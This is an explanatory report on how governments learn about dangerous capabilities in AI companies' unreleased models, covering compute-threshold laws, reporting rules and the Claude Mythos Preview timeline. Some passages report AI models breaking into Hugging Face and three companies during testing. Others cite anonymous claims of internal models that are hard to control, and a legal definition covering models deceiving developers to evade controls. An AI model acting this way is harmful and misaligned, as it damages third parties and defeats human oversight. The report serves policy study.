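# Government detection and reporting of dangerous AI capabilities developed internally

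## What a government can see of an AI company's unreleased models

Government detection of dangerous AI capabilities means finding out that an AI company has an unreleased model that can help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a chemical weapon. The problem exists because companies train, test and use their models well before customers get them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) says that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Some models may never be released. Until a model is released, the company chooses whom to tell about it, unless a law or agreement requires it to report.

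A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because that description fits different models every few months, laws usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training along with the first (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

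Internal use, or internal deployment, means that a company runs a model for its own work or tests while the public has no access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to systems that already perform tasks and produce value inside the company. The wider definition is more useful for considering danger, because a model can also do damage during a test.

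### The public bodies involved

Five bodies receive most of the information that companies give to governments, or do most of the testing:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, judges which models have cyber skills above a classified threshold.
- Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, receives companies' reports under SB 53.
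- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests models for the British government.

The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, the federal standards institute that houses it. By October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Most documents about its work still use the name CAISI.

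The two American federal bodies divide the work roughly by whether it is classified. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, according to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The NSA's role comes from an executive order of June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which has the agency's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing program. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalized the program's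 framework in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore know little about the program's terms.

### Why the same skill repairs and attacks

A dual-use capability is a skill that serves both protection and attack. Finding flaws in software is the standard example.

A program might set aside memory for a name of up to a hundred characters but never check the name's length. A longer name spills into the neighboring memory. Someone can craft a name that overwrites the data telling the program what to run next, and so take control of the computer. A defender who wants to repair such flaws has to read the code, guess which assumption an input could break, build the input and try it. Often the defender must also build an exploit, a demonstration that the resulting crash gives real control, because software makers have long lists of bugs and repair the dangerous ones first. An attacker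 follows the same steps and differs only in the last one, sending the input to somebody else's machine instead of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Even after the maker releases a repair, the attacker can still use the flaw against machines whose owners haven't installed it.

Companies measure such skills with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must produce working exploits for known flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A model's training data may include the answers to a public test, so OpenAI built a second test from recently discovered serious flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which an intruder could also use.

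Testers often evaluate a model's capabilities with its safeguards off. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from carrying out or helping with harmful acts. A thief with a stolen copy, or a user who gets around the filters, could use the model's capabilities without them. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

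Dual-use requests are hard for safeguards to handle, even when the safeguards are on, because the wording seldom reveals the purpose. Scale AI worked with CAISI on a test of 600 chemistry questions that a person might ask for good or bad reasons, and ran it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop reported that the models usually answered a question even when they recognized it as possibly dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

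An evaluation's result also depends on elicitation, which is how hard testers work to bring out a model's full ability. A model with one attempt and no tools may fail at a break-in that it would manage with the right software, many attempts and more time to reason. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, it planned to add options for longer reasoning and an "ultra" mode that splits a job among several sub-agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A tester without those settings would measure a weaker system than some customers use. Weak elicitation understates capability, so passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one.

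### From training to public release

Astra's history gives a fair idea of the stages a model goes through, although companies overlap them and sometimes go back a step.

During training, a company runs the computation on a very large number of chips and saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Its staff know about the run. A cloud provider that rents out the chips can see that a very large job is under way, but not what the model will be able to do. A government normally learns of the run only if a law requires the developer to report it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, provides for a register of large developers, who must file before they develop a frontier model in the state. Kwon and Casper point out that the register identifies companies, not the models they run internally. SB 53 has no register.

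The company's own tests come next, or begin during training. Astra's took weeks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI determined the model's cyber skills could reach the level it calls Critical, and slowed the release to add safety testing. A model can reach that level if it finds unknown flaws on its own and builds exploits against well-defended real systems. Outsiders know about a model at this point only if the company brings them in. They may be officials or hired testers who have agreed to keep quiet. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading unreleased models, so the US government does see some models early. NIST did not say how many unreleased models the companies had, so the figure does not show what share officials saw. The public does not routinely learn anything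 from such testing, because SB 53 does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deployment.

Employees then begin to use the model for work, which may include writing code, analyzing experiments and helping to build the next model. OpenAI says that for Astra and similar models it introduced stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints, monitoring of all the model's actions and reasoning, and an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) that can block internal use. The public knows of these precautions because OpenAI described them. Internal versions can also be more dangerous than the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or start training runs.

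Before a model is released, no customers, outside researchers, journalists or rivals are using it and might notice something odd. Cal OES may have some information, because SB 53 requires large developers to send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential portal through which developers submit these summaries and their incident reports. The law exempts both from public records requests.

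Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them. They base this on the texts of laws and one federal bill as of January 2026, before the executive order and CAISI's newest agreements. Their conclusion still holds after both, because it concerns what officials can learn without a company's help, and the federal arrangements are voluntary.

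Many companies next give a model to a few chosen outsiders. Astra went first to a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program, and only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic had likewise limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026. As SB 53 is worded, giving a model to partners for their own use already counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer must also summarize in the report the catastrophic risks it assessed, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

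The timing of the government's knowledge is easier to trace for GPT-5.6. For about a month before around 20 companies received the model in late June 2026, OpenAI previewed it with officials, including at White House meetings with its chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked for this limited initial release, and described the request as the first of its kind made to an American AI company before a launch. It is less clear how much say officials had over which companies were included. Axios wrote that the government had approved the companies' participation, while OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government.

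Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. They can also ask officials whether a model meets the threshold while it is still under development, but the order doesn't require them to ask.

Public release reveals that a model exists and makes its abilities much harder to hide, because users report odd behavior, researchers probe the model, and competitors compare it with their own. OpenAI announced that Astra would reach paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers within days of the first limited access, but the version they received had its safeguards on and its strongest cyber capabilities held back. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.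 If a system is never released, outsiders can't test it to check the company's account of it.

### A model's existence, its abilities and its accidents

A government may want to know that a model exists, what it can do, or what has gone wrong with it, and it can learn any one of these without the others. Officials who know that a model exists at least know whom to question. If they know what it can do, they can prepare, for instance by helping hospitals and banks fix their software before attackers have the same capability. Learning of an accident or attack, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, helps them limit the damage and look for the cause, but only after the event.

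*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists current and upcoming training runs, evidence of dual-use capabilities, and incidents, including near misses, among the things developers could report. It proposes sharing details of training runs only with governments, because rivals could benefit from them, and sharing information about risks with governments, other developers and independent experts.

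SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but discovering that a model has a dangerous ability does not count as one. The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A company that found in a test that its model could break into well-defended networks could therefore comply fully with the incident rule without ever mentioning that ability in an incident report.

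| Channel | Does the model exist? | What can it do? | What has gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes, if the developer must give notice | No, only a rough hint from its size | No |
| Regular report on internal use | Often, though a summary may not name it | In outline, as the company describes it | Only if the company includes it |
| Incident report | Yes, after the event | Partly, from what happened | Yes, if the event fits the legal definition |
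| Government test | Yes, for models the company submits | Yes, in the most detail | Only what happens in the test |
| Early warning from the company | Yes | Yes, for the skill in question | Not necessarily |
| Whistleblower | Yes, if the insider knows of it | As far as the insider knows | As far as the insider knows |
| Audit or investigation | Yes, with access to records | Yes, with access to test results or the model | Yes, with access to logs and staff |

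To use a power to demand information, officials have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a model's computation, abilities and use to show that the law covers it, but cannot compel a company to hand over those facts until it has shown this. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 that would let the Energy Department request code, training data and the model itself. They argue that a company that never released its model could ignore the bill for years unless an employee spoke up. Regular reports avoid this problem because companies submit them without being asked. But the reports sent to Cal OES only summarize the company's risk assessments, and SB 53 does not require the company to attach the test results or a list of its models.

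## How a dangerous capability can exist before any government knows

A company can create a model that is able to break into networks without intending to, because training a model to be better at programming, reasoning and long tasks in general can also make it better at attacking software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the model's cyber capabilities to its strong coding and reasoning. Officials can't detect a capability that arises this way by watching for a decision to create it, because nobody makes one.

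This explanation does not fit every model. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had directly trained to find software flaws (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) guesses from outside the company that Anthropic did something similar with Mythos. A government is in much the same position whether or not a company trained for the capability, because it cannot see what tasks the company trains a model on.

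The company that develops a model is the first to test it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training suggested Mythos would have very strong general capabilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own infrastructure. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behavior emerged only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Stix and colleagues had warned in 2025 that developers might discover what their systems can do largely by using them. Even a company that wanted to tell a government everything might therefore not know enough to do so during the first weeks.

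A company can use a model internally for a long time without having a reason to tell the government what it can do. A planned release gives it reasons, because the company then wants outside testers, has to describe the model to customers, and would rather not surprise officials with a product that can attack their networks. Before then, telling officials brings little commercial benefit and some risk, since they have shown that they can restrict a model. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models. Companies sometimes tell the government for other reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government about them before announcing them publicly in December 2026.

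### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) uses it as an example of how models spend weeks or months inside a company before being announced. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its most recent regular risk report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so readers of that report would not have learned what Mythos could do.

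The public found out by accident on day 30. Anthropic had left a draft announcement among close to 3,000 unpublished files in an unsecured, searchable data store, and Nolan reported it on March 26. Some customers were already testing the model, which the company described in the draft as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

The date when officials learned is harder to establish. On March 29, 33 days after internal use began, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. This appears to be the earliest public report of the warnings, but it gives no date for when they began. On April 10, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic had warned officials "at least a month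 ago", citing the Axios report, which was then only twelve days old. Anthropic has said that briefing the government was a priority from the start, and its system card lists government organizations among the outside testers, but neither source gives dates. Officials may therefore have learned as early as the first day of internal use or as late as 33 days afterward.

Knowledge of the model spread unevenly within the government. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI companies about their models' security, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes Vance's growing concern to a White House briefing on Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Bessent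 and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian agencies and services such as power and water. Anthropic says it briefed CISA before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that two weeks after the launch, CISA still could not use the model, although some other agencies could. Defense One (2026) reports that CISA got full access only around the start of June, and that the White House had still not set clear rules for using the model. One House committee's staff had to wait until late April for classified briefings, according to Axios' *OpenAI,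 Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

According to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies in early May because the White House cyber office had not. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) published a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on April 28. The bulletin relies on public descriptions and a security vendor's account, so it doesn't show whether the office had also received a confidential report.

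Some of this delay had political causes. The administration had tried to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over a Pentagon contract. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) says this made the model an awkward subject for officials. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, so even a prompt warning to the White House might not have reached the people who repair government systems.

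### How large the jump was

Anthropic said in April that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model found nearly all the flaws without human steering. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

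The most thorough outside review of these claims is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It assesses finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

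The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear and probably lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

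The same review describes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and the much stronger one that partners received in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill. A government official who tested only that version would have missed much of the jump in capability, even with accurate measurements.

### Why companies keep models internal

Stix and colleagues give two main motives for keeping a model internal. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most expensive workers, and a model that can do their job might be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product. If a company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, revenue from customers could seem small by comparison. The other motive is competition. A company that believes the first to reach human-level AI will take most of the market has reason to keep rivals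 from using its best model or learning anything about it. Stix and colleagues mention caution only in a footnote about Voice Engine, a speech system that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. Among their examples of language models held back, the longest delay was six months, for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the research motive. Anthropic reported that its staff used Mythos heavily for coding and producing data. It judged that AI-accelerated research had not caused the model's unusual gains. It also concluded that Mythos was not yet speeding up research dramatically, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Usefulness for research explains why a company would start using a model early, but not why it would refuse to sell it. A company can do both, and Anthropic did charge its partners for Mythos once their credits ran out.

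Secrecy toward rivals is harder to find as a motive in the Mythos case. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for a model that most customers could not buy, which suggests it was not trying to hide the model from competitors. The company did stay silent until the leak, but the leaked document was a draft announcement. This motive is still difficult to rule out, because a company that kept its best model secret to gain an edge would leave little public evidence of it.

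Caution now matters much more than the 2025 account suggested. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos largely because of the model's cyber skills, and that its safety policy did not require this. Cost may also have been a factor, since the leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Nolan also reported that some analysts saw the limited releases as marketing.

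By late 2026 the debate had moved on to whether companies should ever release some models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some described the models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their claims about control, but there is public evidence that internal models are ahead, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow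 releases.

AI companies do not always apply strict safeguards when they use models internally. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the companies often had not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name one. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test during which its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

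These cases show that a dangerous model can affect other companies before its release. Ordinary staff use may be better guarded, since the safeguards were off for testing, which is a sensible way to measure a capability. Outside checks may also come late. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that outsiders had completed their safety tests only after broad internal use had begun.

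### How quickly a government's picture goes out of date

How much a delay of several weeks matters depends on how much models improve in that time. One way to estimate this improvement is to use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

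METR reported in November 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a government's information is *L* months old, the horizon has meanwhile grown by a factor of

2^(*L* / 3.6).

Suppose the length of task that a company's best model can manage half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, and officials believe it is ten hours. If their information is six weeks old, the true figure is about 13 hours. If it is six months old, which is how long OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal, the figure is about 32 hours. With a delay of a year, it would be about 100 hours.

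The calculation assumes that internal models improve smoothly and at the pace METR measured. But they improve in steps, so in a six-week delay a government may miss nothing, or it may miss a jump as large as the one Epoch AI found in Mythos. The doubling time can also shorten. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* makes this point about company insiders, whose two months of extra knowledge would cover far more progress if AI research sped up.

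Time horizons measure skill at software work, so the factor of 3.2 doesn't mean that a model has become 3.2 times as dangerous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that METR's tasks are mostly programming and criticizes the broader conclusions people draw from them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train on the results. Skills that are harder to check may be improving more slowly.

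The danger also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards are on and how well the targets can defend themselves. A small gain in skill can matter a great deal if it lets a model complete an attack that it previously got only halfway through. The risk in a particular field can also stay much the same when a model improves greatly overall. Anthropic found Mythos far more capable than Opus 4.6 overall, for example, but judged that its risk profile for known chemical and biological weapons was effectively the same.

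### Whether public models give enough warning

A government might decide that it doesn't need information from inside AI companies, because the models on sale already show where capability is heading. The history of Mythos gives this view some support. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models showed sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was a marked improvement. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Fortune (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said Mythos was not a "special model".

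The security firm AISLE showed that small models, which anyone can download, could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. But Nolan reported that AISLE's researchers already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and gave the models only those pieces. Mythos had searched whole codebases and tested its own exploits. Experts told Nolan that someone could split a large codebase into pieces and feed each one to a small model, so small models may also be able to find such flaws, but with more labor and skill from the people using them.

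Public models show the direction of progress but are a much poorer guide to its timing. Officials who were surprised in April 2026 that AI could find software flaws had not been paying attention. But if Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, an official who extended the trend would have expected that level of skill around November 2026. Epoch AI's interval would put the date between July 2026 and May 2027. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the trend given its greater size, but that it still crossed a threshold at which its cyber skills became alarming. Even if so, to predict this an outsider would have needed to know that Anthropic had trained a larger model, which the company had not announced.

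Officials also cannot tell from a trend which company has a dangerous model, how well it protects the model from theft, or what staff are using it for, and relying on a trend leaves them less time to prepare. Models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, trail closed models in cyber skill by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If that gap holds and a company keeps a model internal for six months before release, officials who hear about it at the start have about a year to get systems repaired before attackers can download something similar, about twice as long as if they wait for the release.

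## Training compute as the trigger for reporting

Officials who want to hear about a model months before its release need a reporting rule that applies before anyone knows what the model can do. Laws mostly use training compute to trigger reporting. A company has to reserve chips and decide how long to run them before training starts, so it can estimate the total compute before there is a finished model to test. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should make the estimate before the main training run begins.

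A large training run would also be harder for a company to hide than a test result, because it needs thousands of chips, along with data centers and power to run them. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", even further removed from harm than a model's capabilities are, and recommends it mainly because it is easy to measure.

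### Estimating a training run

For dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND.

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each token requires two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

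| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Operations (C) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No | About 2,300 |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | About 9,400 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | About 31,000 |

The last column uses the Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The figures assume Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, as in one of the Commission's examples.

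The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for the smallest model could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, and the figure for the largest could be as low as 8.4 × 10^25, below California's. The formula also covers only the initial training, while both laws count later rounds. The smallest model would cross the EU threshold if later training added 11% to its computation.

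An EU notice contains little beyond an estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and an account of how the developer reached it. A developer who wants an exemption should add actual or expected test results. Without those results, the AI Office learns that a large model is coming, but not whether it can, for example, break into networks.

The EU's notice rules apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so regulators may not be told about a model that the company never means to sell. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research still seems to fall outside them. California's law reaches further because it covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training"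 of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But it doesn't require developers to report that a training run has crossed the compute threshold.

### The first American scheme, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report their plans for training powerful models and how they protected the training and the finished models from theft. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behavior. The order specifically listed help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

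Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That would take about 100,000 H100 chips, and at full speed such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Because such hardware can run models as well as train them, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes, a cluster report shows who could train a frontier model but not whether they are doing so.

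The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defense. It lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department argued in the Federal Register (2024) that military suppliers would need to build advanced AI into their products, so the government had to know who was developing it and whether it was reliable and secure. The department added that the government also had to prepare for enemies who might use such models. Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the law, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the AI policy group ARI.

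On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By October, companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). Commerce treated the answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were. The answers must have covered few finished models, because the department wrote that September that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

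In the same document, Commerce proposed replacing the single survey with quarterly notices. A company would have to disclose any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new large cluster, that was under way or planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

Critics thought this would give officials too little information. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements* called the proposal a good first step but argued that a quarterly snapshot had limited use without more context. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for a voluntary way for individual staff and outsiders to report too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required companies to run specific tests or to report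 that a particular capability had emerged.

If the rule had been in force and Claude Mythos Preview's training had passed 10^26 operations, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to disclose the run in the quarterly notice due by January 15, 2026, nearly six weeks before staff began using the model. But Commerce would probably have asked its questions before the most important test results existed. Unless officials kept asking, they would have learned late what the model could do. The next notice was due on April 15, eight days after the public announcement, and Anthropic would then have had another 30 days to answer questions about that notice.

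Commerce never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as he told Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation immediately halted the order's reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposal at the "final rule stage", as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows. The executive order of June 2026 instead used voluntary access and a classified threshold for cyber capability.

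### What officials can learn without the developer

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which know who their customers are and how much hardware each one uses. To use this knowledge, Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers to report any foreign customer training a model above the thresholds, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in January 2024 but never finalized it. According to ARI, the new administration froze it along with other rules a year later.

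Officials would learn from such a report that a training run exists and who the customer is. But the proposal would not have covered American customers or any developer with its own data centers. A customer could also split a job among several providers so that none of them saw the whole run.

Chip sales can show who is gathering enough hardware for a large run, sometimes long before it starts. The US government sees some of these sales through export licenses. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. A later draft rule would have tied export licenses to the buyer's planned computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Officials would have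 learned more about what foreign buyers were building, but the administration withdrew the draft in March. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration (Freifeld, 2026). Export licenses don't cover an American chipmaker's sales to an American AI company. A sale also doesn't show whether the buyer will use the chips for one large run, many small ones, or a service for customers.

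Satellite images can reveal a data center while it is still under construction. Analysts can measure the halls, count the cooling units and look for new power lines, then estimate how many chips the site could hold. The images don't show which chips are inside, who has rented them or what they are computing.

Power use helps show how much of that capacity is active. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. The 31,000 chips in the largest example would need about 44 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. A utility would know about a customer of that size, although a company with its own generators could keep much of its demand off the utility's meters.

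It is harder to tell what the power is for. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio in which running models takes about four times as much computation as training them. If most of the power goes to running models, a government can't tell an undisclosed training run from a popular chatbot by the total alone.

None of these methods would have revealed that Mythos could attack software. They are more useful for checking what companies report. If a developer has taken over a site large enough for a 10^26 run and reports no run, officials at least have a reason to ask what the site is for.

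### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

After its initial training, a model can gain a great deal of skill through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. The formula 6ND omits the computation the model uses to generate those attempts. Legal definitions cover this computation better. California explicitly counts reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, and the Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, including any data the developer discards.

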